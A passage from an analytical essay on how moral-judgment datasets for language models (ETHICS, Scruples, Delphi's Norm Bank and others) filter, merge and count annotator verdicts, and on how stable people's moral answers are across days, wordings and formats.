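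The word "clearly" can also reverse a label. Nine of the ten imaginary annotators who first judged Dana chose "wrong" over "not wrong", but six of the nine thought it depended on the reason. If asked whether Dana did something *clearly* wrong, those six would probably say no, and the label would become "not clearly wrong" by seven to three. The qualifier is easily dropped later. When Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-3, an early large language model, on the short cases, their prompts used only the labels "wrong" and "not wrong".

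Five other workers then relabelled each short case, and the researchers kept only the cases on which at least four agreed. They didn't save the unfiltered data, so nobody can count the cases the filter removed or check what they had in common.

### What a four-of-five filter lets through

Suppose a share $p$ of the annotator pool would answer "wrong", and five people from the pool label the case independently. The chance that at least four of them agree is

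$$P(\text{kept}) = \left[p^5 + 5p^4(1-p)\right] + \left[(1-p)^5 + 5(1-p)^4p\right]$$

The first bracket covers panels that agree on "wrong", and the second covers panels that agree on the opposite answer. This assumes that the five panel members only had to agree with one another. If they also had to match the writer's label, an evenly split case would pass half as often.

| Share of the pool that dissents | Chance that the case passes | Chance that it passes with the minority's label |
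|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37.5% | no minority |
| 40% | 42% | 9% |
| 30% | 56% | 3% |
| 20% | 74% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 92% | less than 0.1% |

The filter rarely lets the minority's answer become the label, but it often keeps cases that divide people. Dana's case would pass 92 percent of the time with the plain question, nearly always labeled "wrong". With the "clearly wrong" question, it would pass 56 percent of the time, usually labeled "not clearly wrong". So the filter wouldn't reliably remove a case whose label depends on one word in the question.

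In a hypothetical set of 1,000 candidate cases, 5 percent of people dissent on 600 cases, 30 percent dissent on 200, and opinion is evenly split on the other 200. The filter would keep about 586, 112 and 75 of these cases, respectively. The last two groups, where opinion is divided, would fall from 40 percent of the candidates to 24 percent of the finished dataset, and nothing in the dataset would distinguish them from the rest.

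Agreement statistics are misleading if researchers calculate them from the same answers they used to filter the cases. Suppose five annotators each flip a coin for every case. Before filtering, pairs of annotators agree half the time on average, and kappa is 0. If researchers keep only the cases where at least four of the five gave the same answer, pairs agree 67 percent of the time on average and kappa rises to 0.33, even though the answers are still random. To get an accurate estimate of agreement on the remaining cases, researchers need answers from new annotators.

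A larger panel filters cases better than a stricter agreement rule. If all five people had to agree, an evenly split case would pass 6 percent of the time, but a case with 10 percent dissent would pass only 59 percent of the time. If 16 of 20 had to agree, the same 80 percent threshold as four of five, those rates would be about 1 percent and 96 percent. A case with 30 percent dissent would still pass 24 percent of the time, and the labels would cost four times as much as with a panel of five.

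Hendrycks and colleagues had ten English-speaking annotators from India relabel each short case in their test set, and the majority answer matched the existing label 93.9 percent of the time. The researchers suspect that idioms and misunderstandings caused many of the mismatches. This agreement is good evidence that few of these cases are close to an even split, because a new majority would match the existing label of an evenly split case only half the time.

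The check is less able to detect moderate disagreement, because when opinion is split 70–30, a majority of ten annotators usually still gives the more common answer. If the Indian annotators' views were distributed like the original annotators', and every other case matched perfectly, 30 percent of annotators could dissent on about 40 percent of the test cases without pushing the match rate below 93.9 percent. The share of the ten who agreed on each case would be more informative than the majority's answer.

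Any wrong labels may be more common in a second, harder test set, which the researchers built from the cases on which two small AI models made the largest errors. A case with the minority's label would often look like a model error, and the researchers filtered only the ordinary test set again for agreement. One model's accuracy fell from 90.4 percent on the ordinary set to 63.4 percent on the hard one. Most of that drop probably reflects the choice of hard cases, but questionable labels could explain some of it.

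### Counting votes on Reddit

The long cases are posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Hendrycks and colleagues kept posts with at least 100 votes, of which at least 95 percent favoured the same judgment. One post that passed this filter and was labelled clearly wrong describes an unemployed engineer who pretends to have a job and spends each working day in a library.

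This filter would be much stricter than the one for short cases if people voted independently. With 100 independent votes, a post with 10 percent dissent would pass only about 6 percent of the time, and a post with 30 percent dissent practically never. The actual votes weren't independent, because the researchers added up the upvotes (clicks of approval) on every comment that gave a clear judgment, and a single popular comment can supply nearly all of them. People may also upvote a comment because it is funny or well written.

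*Scruples* takes posts from the same forum but counts each comment as one vote. Suppose nine commenters side with Dana and get two upvotes each, while one condemns her and gets 400. Under the ETHICS rule, which counts upvotes, 96 percent of the votes condemn Dana, and the post passes the agreement filter as clearly wrong. Under the *Scruples* rule, nine of the ten votes are on her side. Both ways of counting are reasonable. The example is extreme, but the difference could affect real posts.

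Commenters can also read earlier comments before they answer, and the experiment by Chen, Shin and colleagues suggests that this sways some of them. Some of the 95 percent agreement may therefore come from commenters being influenced by earlier comments.

Hendrycks and colleagues also set apart about 1,000 contentious posts, on which each side received 40 to 60 percent of the vote. In one, someone accepts a promotion without asking their girlfriend, who wants to move away. Posts with majorities between 60 and 95 percent are in neither collection, so the long cases leave out ordinary disagreement, such as an 80–20 split.

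The researchers used the contentious posts to test whether models were less certain about them than about the clear ones. Three models scored between 56 and 69 percent, where 50 percent means that a model's uncertainty does not help tell the two kinds of post apart. Those models date from 2018 and 2019, and current ones may do better. The test was also easier than everyday use in one respect, because it compared near-unanimous posts only with nearly even splits.

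### When the filter is defensible

Hendrycks and colleagues intended ETHICS to test understanding of everyday ethics, and their documentation says it isn't for dilemmas or cases on which people disagree significantly. This limited scope is well justified when a developer wants to know whether a model recognises that kicking a dog is wrong. A few contested cases do little harm in such a test, since they mostly lower the highest score a model can reach.

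The defence doesn't cover every use of the labels. Hendrycks and colleagues write of "shared human values" and "widespread moral judgments". To support a claim about moral judgments in general, researchers would need to sample cases at random and report how many failed the filter.

A high score is also weak evidence of how a model handles contested questions. In a review of 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar found that evaluations mainly test whether models match human judgments of curated scenarios. A company that uses such a score to justify deploying a moral adviser is relying on results from the cases where people least need advice.

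### From five verdicts to two

Commenters on the Reddit forum can say that a story's author, the other person, everyone or nobody is in the wrong, or that they need more information. *Scruples* keeps the counts for all five verdicts, 626,714 in total for 32,766 stories. In a sample of the stories, 54.4 percent of the verdicts blamed the other person, 29.8 percent the author, 4.8 percent everyone and 8.9 percent nobody, while 2.1 percent were requests for more information. *Scruples* also gives each story a single label, its most common verdict.

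That label can be unstable, since half the stories have eight verdicts or fewer. *Scruples* estimates that even an ideal predictor, which knows how the whole community would vote on each story, would reach an F1 score of only about 0.71 against the stored labels, where 1 is perfect. The score gives all five verdicts equal weight, so it partly reflects how hard the rare ones are to predict. For the paired actions in the other part of *Scruples*, the estimate is 0.85.

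The researchers also trained two language models on the share of people giving each verdict. Both predicted the distribution of verdicts slightly better than when trained on the most common verdict alone, but the improvement was small compared with the remaining gap between them and the ideal predictor.

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* introduces the Moral Dilemma Dataset, which draws on the same forum but keeps only two verdicts. The researchers collected 22,451 posts and 684,360 comments, dropped comments that blamed everyone or nobody or asked for more information, and relabelled the rest as "acceptable" or "unacceptable". The paper states that the two remaining verdicts made up 98.6 percent of the total, but it also gives their shares as 63 and 27 percent, which would leave 10 percent for the others. In the *Scruples* sample, the other three verdicts made up 16 percent.

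Dropping verdicts that blame both people can matter a lot for an individual post. Suppose Dana reads her partner's messages, finds proof of an affair, and asks a forum whether she was wrong to read them. Six of ten commenters say that both partners behaved badly, three blame only her partner, and one blames only Dana. If the six are dropped, three of the remaining four commenters blame only her partner.

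| Merging rule | Label | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Use the most common of the five verdicts | everyone is in the wrong | 6 of 10 |
| Count everyone who finds fault with Dana | wrong | 7 of 10 |
| Keep only verdicts that blame one side | acceptable | 3 of 4 |

The last rule, used in the Moral Dilemma Dataset, gives a 75 percent consensus that Dana acted acceptably, even though seven of the ten commenters found fault with her. The soft label shows the full split only between the two verdicts the rule keeps.

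To stop language models from recognising posts they had seen in training, the researchers also had a model reword each post and kept only the 7.2 percent it no longer linked to the forum. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 verdicts, about 32 each. The filter didn't select for agreement, but posts that are hard to recognise may differ from typical ones in other ways.

The researchers divided the dilemmas into five bands by level of consensus, from 0.5–0.6 to 0.9–1.0, with 323 or 324 dilemmas in each. An ordinary sample of posts is unlikely to split this evenly, so the band sizes shouldn't be used to estimate how often people disagree.

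The results by agreement band show how much an agreement filter could inflate a model's apparent accuracy. When people largely agreed, language models gave "acceptable" verdicts at close to the human rate. On the most divided dilemmas, the GPT models were off by about 34 percentage points on average. Some of this difference is arithmetic, because a model that always gives the majority's verdict is off by 5 points on a 95–5 split and by 45 on a 55–45 split. That model would look almost perfect on a test containing only 95–5 splits.

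### How the Norm Bank merges different questions

Delphi's training data, called the Norm Bank, combines labels from datasets that asked people to do different things. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, describe how they converted most of these labels into three classes: positive, negative and discretionary, which means that the decision is up to the individual. The four main sources supplied these examples:

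| Source | What people originally did | How the Norm Bank labels the case | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | Judged the action in a social rule | Positive, discretionary or negative | 971,620 |
| Moral Stories | Wrote one action that follows a norm and one that breaks it | Positive for the first, negative for the second | 144,000 |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | Judged whether an online post was offensive or lewd | Negative for posting it if so, otherwise positive | 28,242 |
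| ETHICS (short cases) | Wrote and relabelled acts as "clearly wrong" or "not clearly wrong" | Two classes, with phrases such as "It's good" | 20,948 |

Only the Social Chemistry labels include the discretionary class. For ETHICS, the researchers replaced each label with a phrase from a hand-written list. The label for "I used the food with permission", for example, became "It's good". That phrase fits a harmless act, but the original label only meant that the act was not clearly wrong, so the same conversion could label a doubtful act as good.

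The Moral Stories labels record the instructions writers followed when they wrote the two actions. The offensive posts add another kind of judgment, because an annotator can find a joke lewd without thinking it was wrong to post it. Talat and colleagues' complaint that Delphi's data mix several kinds of judgment therefore applies to the conversion as well as the original questions.

In another 477,514 examples, the task is to judge whether a rule is correct. The researchers took rules from Social Chemistry and produced their opposites with partly automatic methods. "It's okay to turn down trips you don't want to attend" got the answer "Yes, it's ok", and "It's wrong to turn down trips you don't want to attend" got "No, it's ok". One person's judgment therefore became two examples that were constructed to agree. The remaining 28,296 examples are comparisons from *Scruples*, for a total of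 1,670,620.

That total is much larger than the number of separate judgments because the researchers also rewrote statements as questions and added background to them. Actions from Moral Stories can appear in six forms, those from Social Chemistry in four, and those from the other two sources in two. If every action appears in all its forms, the 1.16 million examples in the table come from only about 290,000 actions. This repetition helps a model handle different phrasings but adds no evidence about what people think.

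Most of those actions come from Social Chemistry, which has 365,000 sets of annotations for 292,000 rules. If every rule has at least one set, at least three quarters of the rules have exactly one. A "negative" label in the Norm Bank can therefore reflect one worker's opinion (Social Chemistry), a writer's assignment (Moral Stories), or the agreement of at least four people out of five (ETHICS), and the label looks the same in all three cases.

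In the 2025 journal version, Jiang and colleagues still describe the Norm Bank as 1.7 million crowdsourced moral judgments, but now add that these came mainly from educated, white crowd workers in the United States. Delphi's answers matched 92.8 percent of the labels on examples it hadn't seen in training. This measures how well the model learned the converted labels. It can't measure how many people agree with its answers, because the Norm Bank probably has only one person's judgment for most of the underlying actions.

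## Whether a judgment can be measured apart from the question

When two protocols give different labels, at least one of them may misrepresent what annotators think. To find out which, researchers would need evidence of annotators' judgments that doesn't depend on either protocol. They can only learn about judgments by asking questions, but they can change the question in ways that shouldn't matter and see whether the answer stays the same.

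Suppose an annotator says that Dana was wrong to read her partner's messages. If that is a settled judgment, three things should hold:

- The annotator gives the same answer to the same question a week later.
- The annotator gives matching answers to logically equivalent questions. Someone who says yes to "Would you have read them?" says no to "Would you have left them unread?"
- The annotator's yes/no answer, rating and written verdict all point the same way.

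Each of these tests can mislead on its own. A question whose wording makes people more likely to answer "wrong" will probably have the same effect a week later, so their answers can be stable and still depend on the wording.

### The same question on another day

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, and people took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The researchers included the same six pairs in every session, shuffling the patients' positions and the order of the facts to make the repeats harder to recognise. They meant three of these pairs to be easy and three to divide people. They analysed 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second, all of whom had answered at least half of the questions.

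In the second study, people gave their usual answer to the easy pairs at least 99 percent of the time, but to the contested pairs 86 to 88 percent. Only five of the 52 people answered every repeated pair the same way each time. In the first study, people gave their usual answer to the three harder pairs 90 to 95 percent of the time.

These percentages can't fall below 50, because the usual answer is whichever one a person gave more often. Someone who answered 20 times by flipping a coin would score about 59 percent on average, and people scored well above that on the contested pairs. The published averages and spreads imply that two answers from the same person to a contested pair differed about a fifth of the time, compared with 40 to 50 percent of the time for answers from two different people.

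Boerstler and colleagues compared statistical models of each person's choices, with less reassuring results. In the second study, models fitted to one person's separate sessions made the same prediction 80 percent of the time, and models of different people did so 73 percent of the time. That gap probably understates how consistent people were, because each session model was fitted to about 60 answers, while the models of different people were fitted to all their sessions, which should make them less noisy. Even for a simulated person who followed one fixed rule, the session models' predictions matched only 89 percent of the time.

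Carelessness doesn't seem to explain most of the changes. In the second study, people were asked to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2 percent of the time. They also took longer when they departed from their usual choice, with a median of 8 seconds on each contested pair, compared with 6 when they kept to it. People changed most when they valued the two patients about equally, as estimated from their other choices.

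Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. Depending on the pair, 6 to 20 percent of answers differed from the person's usual one, and answers were again less stable for pairs with more trade-offs. Some people came to rely more on the patient feature they considered most important, while others kept changing how much weight they gave each feature. Someone who used a simpler rule in a later session may have worked out what mattered, or may have been tired. Keswani and colleagues conclude that these explanations can't be distinguished from the choices alone, which matters to a developer deciding whether to train a model on the earlier or later answers.

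People also change their answers on graded scales when asked the same question again. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, had 288 people rate the same six sacrificial dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart, on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it". On average, 14 percent of ratings crossed the midpoint, although 46 percent of people did not cross it on any dilemma. The ratings that crossed moved by 3.6 points on average, so many of them were more than small shifts around the midpoint.

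People who had crossed the midpoint between the first two sessions were more likely to cross it again in a third. If they had changed their minds for good reasons, their new verdicts should have lasted. People who reported changing their minds after thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them accounted for only about a fifth of the crossings.

The 14 percent rate with no change of format gives a rough baseline for experiments that ask the same people in two formats. In the French experiment with two boxes and a continuous bar, 15 percent of answers changed sides between formats. The statements and the time between answers were different, so subtracting one percentage from the other wouldn't isolate the effect of format. Still, the similar rates make it more likely that ordinary instability caused much of the French result.

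### What changing answers imply

Unstable answers are what one would expect if people form their verdicts in answering. But a person with a fixed, weak leaning would also give unstable answers. Suppose a person leans towards one patient by an amount $d$, and passing moods and thoughts add random noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ each time they answer. The chance that they give the answer they lean towards is

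$$P(\text{usual answer}) = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sigma}\right)$$

A person with a leaning of $1.1\sigma$ gives the usual answer 86 percent of the time, and a person with a leaning of $2.3\sigma$ gives it 99 percent. This model fits the kidney results well, since people changed their answers mostly when the patients were closely matched. It fits the large jumps in the sacrificial dilemmas less well. A person who moves from 2 to 6 on a seven-point scale may have focused on a different feature of the case, or misread it.

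Stable answers don't show that people had a verdict in advance, either. Someone who has never thought about kidney patients could form a verdict only when asked and still give the same answer each time, because they work it out from a lasting belief that children matter more than drinking habits.

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, found stronger signs of construction. They gave people a paper survey of moral opinions and used a magic trick to reverse some of the answers moments later. Most of the reversals went unnoticed, and 69 percent of participants missed at least one of two. Participants often argued coherently against their original answers. Some may have trusted what they saw on their own form rather than reached a new verdict. Still, the result shows that a fluent defence of a verdict is weak evidence that the person held it beforehand.

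Random instability in people's answers usually lowers the agreement seen in the labels. If 70 of 100 people lean towards one patient and everyone gives their usual answer 86 percent of the time, only about 64 will choose that patient on a given day. To make a divided group look united, a protocol has to push many people towards the same answer.

### Reversing the question

Researchers can look for such a push by reversing what "yes" means. 404 Media gives an example from one experiment, in which a person has a job they hate but that helps many people. They can be asked "Do you quit?" or "Do you stay?" Unlike "forbid" and "allow", these options leave no room in between, because anyone who doesn't quit stays. Here is how two imaginary groups might answer:

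| | Yes to "Do you quit?" | Yes to "Do you stay?" | Share choosing to quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent group | 60% | 40% | 60% with either question |
| Group that leans towards "no" | 40% | 20% | 40% with the first question, 80% with the second |

In the group that leans towards "no", the majority label depends on which version of the question is asked. Averaging the two versions gives 60 percent again, as long as the lean towards "no" is equally strong in both.

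Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared people and language models in this way in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*. Two of their experiments, both preregistered, tested 474 people on realistic moral dilemmas and 491 on everyday conflicts from Reddit. Most of the models leaned towards "no", so their decisions flipped with the wording, but people showed no such lean. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* that wording had some influence on people, but far less than on the models.

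This is good evidence against a general human bias towards "yes" or "no" in moral dilemmas. It is weaker evidence that each person would answer both versions consistently, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the average. It also doesn't cover pairs such as "wrong" and "acceptable", where an indifferent person can reject both.

The models' bias seems to come from how developers prepare them for use as chatbots. Cheung and colleagues found the bias in a version of Llama 3.1 fine-tuned for chat, but not in the version without fine-tuning or in one fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments.

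### Asking people in different formats

People are less consistent when the task itself changes. In six studies with 719 people, Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2024), in *Moral preference reversals*, compared directly killing one person to save many others with indirectly causing one person's death to save a few. Participants chose the more moral act, rated each act, or did a matching task, filling in the number of lives saved that would make the two acts equally right. Someone who answers that directly killing one person to save 40 is as right as indirectly killing one to save 5 implies that directly killing one to save 100 would be better than the indirect killing.

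An earlier poster, *Violations of Procedure Invariance in Moral Judgments of Sacrificial Dilemmas* (2023), gives the share of pairs in which people favoured the direct killing that saved 100:

| Task | Different people in each task | Students tested twice, about two weeks apart |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing | 60% | 54% |
| Rating | 53% | 52% |
| Matching | 92–93% | 86% |

Answers that were split about evenly in one task were nearly unanimous in another. The students who chose and the students who rated gave almost the same results, but these same students gave different results when matching. The gap of more than 30 points is also too one-sided to be ordinary instability, which would move answers in both directions.

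Matching may not be an equally good way to ask. The task makes people think about numbers, and it only works if some number of lives would make the acts equal. A person who thinks direct killing is wrong however many lives it saves has no accurate answer to give. The difference between tasks still shows how much the verdict depends on what people attend to. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* reports a similar pattern in three studies with 500 people. Participants gave more weight to a treatment's effectiveness, relative to quality of life, when they filled in a matching value than when they chose or rated.

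Landy and colleagues also found that comparing the acts changed the result. When each person saw only one kind of act, ratings were clearly lower for the direct killing (0.13 against 1.32, where higher means more right). People who saw both side by side rated them almost the same (0.59 against 0.50). Landy and colleagues conclude that people construct at least some moral judgments in the moment. The disagreement between the Moral Machine's dilemmas and its critics' surveys could have the same source.

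### Separating the answer from its form

Reversing a question can change the answers without showing why. Answering "yes" to a yes/no question means choosing a word, affirming what the question proposes and, often, picking the option printed first. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separates these influences in ten language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The experiment ran 1.35 million trials on 20 moral dilemmas, with the models set to various levels of reasoning.

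The design uses every combination of several changes. Half the questions ask whether the model approves of an act, and half ask whether it opposes the act. Within each half, "yes" comes first in some versions and "no" in others. This shows whether a model's preference is for the word "no", wherever it appears, or for the last line of the list. Huang then replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, and varied which label stood for which answer. Any preference for affirming that remains can't come from the word, the label or the position.

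Two models, both with reasoning switched off, show why this matters. The numbers run from −1 to 1, and negative ones mean a pull towards "no" or towards the option printed last:

| | Effect of reversing the question | Part due to the word | Part due to position | Pull towards affirming, with neutral labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | 0.04 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | 0.42 |

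Sonnet 4.5 appears strongly biased towards rejecting, but its bias was mostly towards the word "no". GPT-5.6-Luna would pass a simple reversal test, yet it had the largest bias towards affirming of any model tested. Reversing a yes/no question can't separate a bias towards affirming from a bias towards the word "yes", because the two always go together, and a bias towards one could offset a bias against the other.

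The effects were largest on dilemmas where a model was nearly undecided. Huang describes this with

$$p_{\pm} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta \pm m)/s}}$$

Here $\theta$ is how strongly the model favours an act, $m$ is the size of the push from the form of the question, and $s$ is how gradually the answers change as $\theta$ changes. The two values of $p$ are the probabilities that the model endorses the act when the form pushes towards it and when the form pushes away from it. If $m$ and $s$ are both 0.2, an undecided model ($\theta = 0$) endorses the act 73 percent of the time in one form and 27 percent in the other. When $\theta = 1$, the figures are 99.8 and 98.2 percent. A test made up of easy cases would therefore show little effect from almost any question format.

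To estimate $\theta$ without a yes/no question, Huang had the models rate each of the two possible acts using 24 versions of the rating task, which varied in scale and wording. In another task, the models stated their decision in their own words, and a separate model classified it. The models took a side in 97.5 percent of these answers. Two classifying models from different companies agreed on 99.3 percent of the answers they both scored, and they never assigned an answer to opposite sides.

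The free-text decisions matched the ratings closely, with a median correlation of 0.87 across 21 model settings. They matched the average of the reversed yes/no questions just as closely. A correlation this high means the methods put the dilemmas in a similar order, but they could still put some dilemmas on different sides, because shifting every answer by the same amount leaves a correlation unchanged. All the methods used the same stories, so the comparison wouldn't reveal a detail that biased every version.

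### Running the design on people

People remember their earlier answers, whereas a model starts each trial with no memory of the others. To run the design with people, researchers would therefore have to use a split ballot, in which each person sees only one version of each dilemma.

Such an experiment is feasible. Two versions each of the question, the labels and the order make eight combinations, and each effect is measured by comparing one half of the participants with the other. If each person answered all 20 dilemmas once, about 1,540 people would be enough to estimate each effect on each dilemma to within five percentage points. The results would show which majority labels flip when only the form changes, and whether opinion on those dilemmas is nearly evenly split.

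A free-text version would be especially useful for moral annotation. People could write "it depends on whether her partner had lied before" without having seen "it depends" on a list. If many did, a listed option could not have suggested the conditional view to them. Coders would still need a protocol for classifying the answers and might disagree about borderline ones. In the experiment on models, the remaining disagreements between classifiers were all about whether an answer took a side.

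The models' results can't replace this experiment. People didn't share the models' lean towards "no", so the two groups can differ in the effects the design measures. Their preferences also differ. Dickerson and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred kidney patients with fewer dependents, while most people preferred those with more. Huang measured whether each model was consistent with itself, which doesn't show how a population of people with different values would respond. The method does carry over to people, as does the finding that several formats can converge even when a single yes/no question is badly biased.

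### When a case fails the tests

Suppose annotators' answers about Dana change with the day, the wording or the format. They may have no judgment about her, several judgments, or one that is too weak to survive rewording. Each possibility should leave a different pattern:

| | Same question later | Equivalent wording | Another format |
|---|---|---|---|
| No judgment | Answers change about as often as chance predicts, unless the question pushes people one way | Answers follow the push of the wording | Answers follow the push of the format |
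| Several judgments | Each question gets stable answers | Answers match if the wording asks for the same judgment | Answers differ in a stable, predictable way |
| One weak judgment | Answers usually stay the same | Answers change mainly in close cases | Answers usually point the same way, with more exceptions in close cases |

The contested kidney pairs look most like weak judgments, since people returned to their usual answer far more often than chance would predict. Wrongness and blame are the clearest example of several judgments, because they respond differently to the same facts. The matching results could also reflect several judgments, if thinking about numbers prompts a judgment about consequences that choosing does not. To check, researchers would have to repeat each task with the same people. If students favoured the direct killing every time they did the matching task and rejected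 it every time they did the choice task, they would hold two stable judgments that conflict.

It is hardest to show that people have no judgment at all, because answers close to chance could also come from people who are torn, indifferent or not paying attention. Boerstler and colleagues point out that an indifferent person may even follow a consistent policy of picking either patient when the two seem equal. Offering a coin flip as an answer would help, because an indifferent person could choose it every time and so give stable answers.

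A dataset can also contain all three kinds of case, so a result for one dilemma may not apply to the next. *Order effects in moral judgment* (2012) argues that the order of dilemmas changes verdicts only on acts that people normally find acceptable, and only when those acts come right after one that people find unacceptable. An experiment largely confirmed this. Researchers who tested only the unacceptable acts would have concluded that order makes no difference.
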